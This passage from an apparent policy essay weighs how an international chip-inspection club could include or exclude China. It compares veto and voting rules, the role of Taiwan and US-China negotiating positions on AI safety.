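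This example assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on studying American models after their release. If it does, a delay in the United States would also slow China. Either way, members that test for longer than their lead lasts have to fall behind or abandon the tests. To avoid that choice, they could try to lengthen the lead with stricter chip controls, or they could persuade China to require the same tests.

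China might adopt some safety rules without joining a club. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that Chinese ministries gave "misuse and abuse" of technology as a reason for the October export controls. China also has its own reasons to fear an AI system that helps criminals or escapes control. But without inspections, other countries could not tell whether Chinese companies followed the rules, and China would have the same doubts about American companies.

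Official talks between the US and China have not yet covered inspections. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

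Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Xi's words sound more favourable to common rules than Trump's, but a call for human control does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

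### China inside with a veto

If China joined, the club could cover Chinese-made chips, which it cannot control by excluding China. Inspectors would register Huawei's chips at the factory, and Huawei could sell them only to certified data centres in member countries. China would have to reveal how many chips it makes and open its data centres to inspectors. The United States would have to let China buy advanced chips on the same terms as other members and accept inspections of its own companies, perhaps by teams that included Chinese experts.

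Beijing and Washington would both find this difficult. According to the Fudan analysis, American inspections of foreign data centres would threaten the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. Chinese officials might object less to an international team than to an American one, but the team would still see sensitive sites. The US president would have to persuade a Congress that is trying to ban Blackwell sales to China altogether.

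Taiwan would be a further problem. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the club would need its cooperation from the start, but China would probably refuse to accept it as an equal member. The Kimberley Process recognises the controls of "Chinese Taipei" without listing it as a participant, and a chip club could copy that arrangement. The club would then be asking Taiwan, its most important manufacturer, to follow rules Taiwan couldn't vote on.

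A veto would make membership safer for China, because the other members could not suspend it or change the rules without its consent. It would also let China block an investigation of a Chinese company, much as Russia has kept the war in Ukraine off the Kimberley Process's agenda. The United States could use its own veto to protect Nvidia or an American cloud company.

How harmful a veto is depends on what happens when members disagree. If chip shipments continue until every member agrees to stop them, a member that breaks the rules can protect its supply by objecting. If each delivery needs every member's approval, any member can cut off another's supply, and China would probably not accept a rule that let a single American objection stop its imports.

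The club could get around this by giving members a veto over new rules but not over individual deliveries. Inspectors would release chips in small batches, each only after the buyer had accounted for the previous one. A failed inspection would automatically stop the next batch. Small batches would also limit how many chips China could collect before leaving the club. But the arrangement would work only against a member that still needed the deliveries, and both governments would have to trust the inspectors with decisions they now make themselves.

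### China inside without a veto

Voting could remove the power of a single government to block a decision, but it would not remove the power of alliances. For a club of 20 members, four possible rules for suspending one of them would work like this:

| Rule | What suspension requires | Fewest members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | 1, including the accused |
| Consensus without the accused | No objections from the other 19 | 1 ally |
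| Three-quarters majority | 15 votes | 6 |
| Simple majority | 11 votes | 10 |

Excluding only the accused member from the decision would be a weak reform. Zimbabwe had a reliable ally in Namibia, and a single ally could protect a member of the chip club too. Requiring a three-quarters majority is more promising, since China would need five other governments to vote with it to block a decision.

The United States would also need five, but could find them more easily because Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other likely founders are its allies or close partners. China would therefore give up a veto while the United States in effect kept one. To make the terms more equal, the club could require separate majorities among countries that supply chips and countries that mainly buy them. No single state could then block a decision, and American allies could not pass one without support from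 buyers such as Brazil, Malaysia and India. Members would have to agree on which group China belonged to, since it is both a large buyer and a growing producer.

Neither government has shown much interest in letting other countries outvote it on AI. The United States has kept the WTO's appeals court from working and, under Trump, rejects global AI regulation. China has joined the substitute arrangement for WTO appeals, so it accepts some binding rulings that it cannot block. But those rulings concern trade, while a ruling about a data centre could affect China's armed forces.

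A vote to suspend a member would also affect China and the United States unequally, and China would know this when it negotiated. If members suspended China, Taiwan could stop deliveries, although Huawei would keep producing chips. If they suspended the United States, the other suppliers would have to withhold parts from the companies that design most of the world's AI chips, and several of those suppliers depend on the United States for their defence.

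China will probably have less reason to accept such terms as Huawei's output grows. It is short of chips, so it has something to gain from joining now, but it may prefer to wait if it expects to make enough of its own by the end of the decade.
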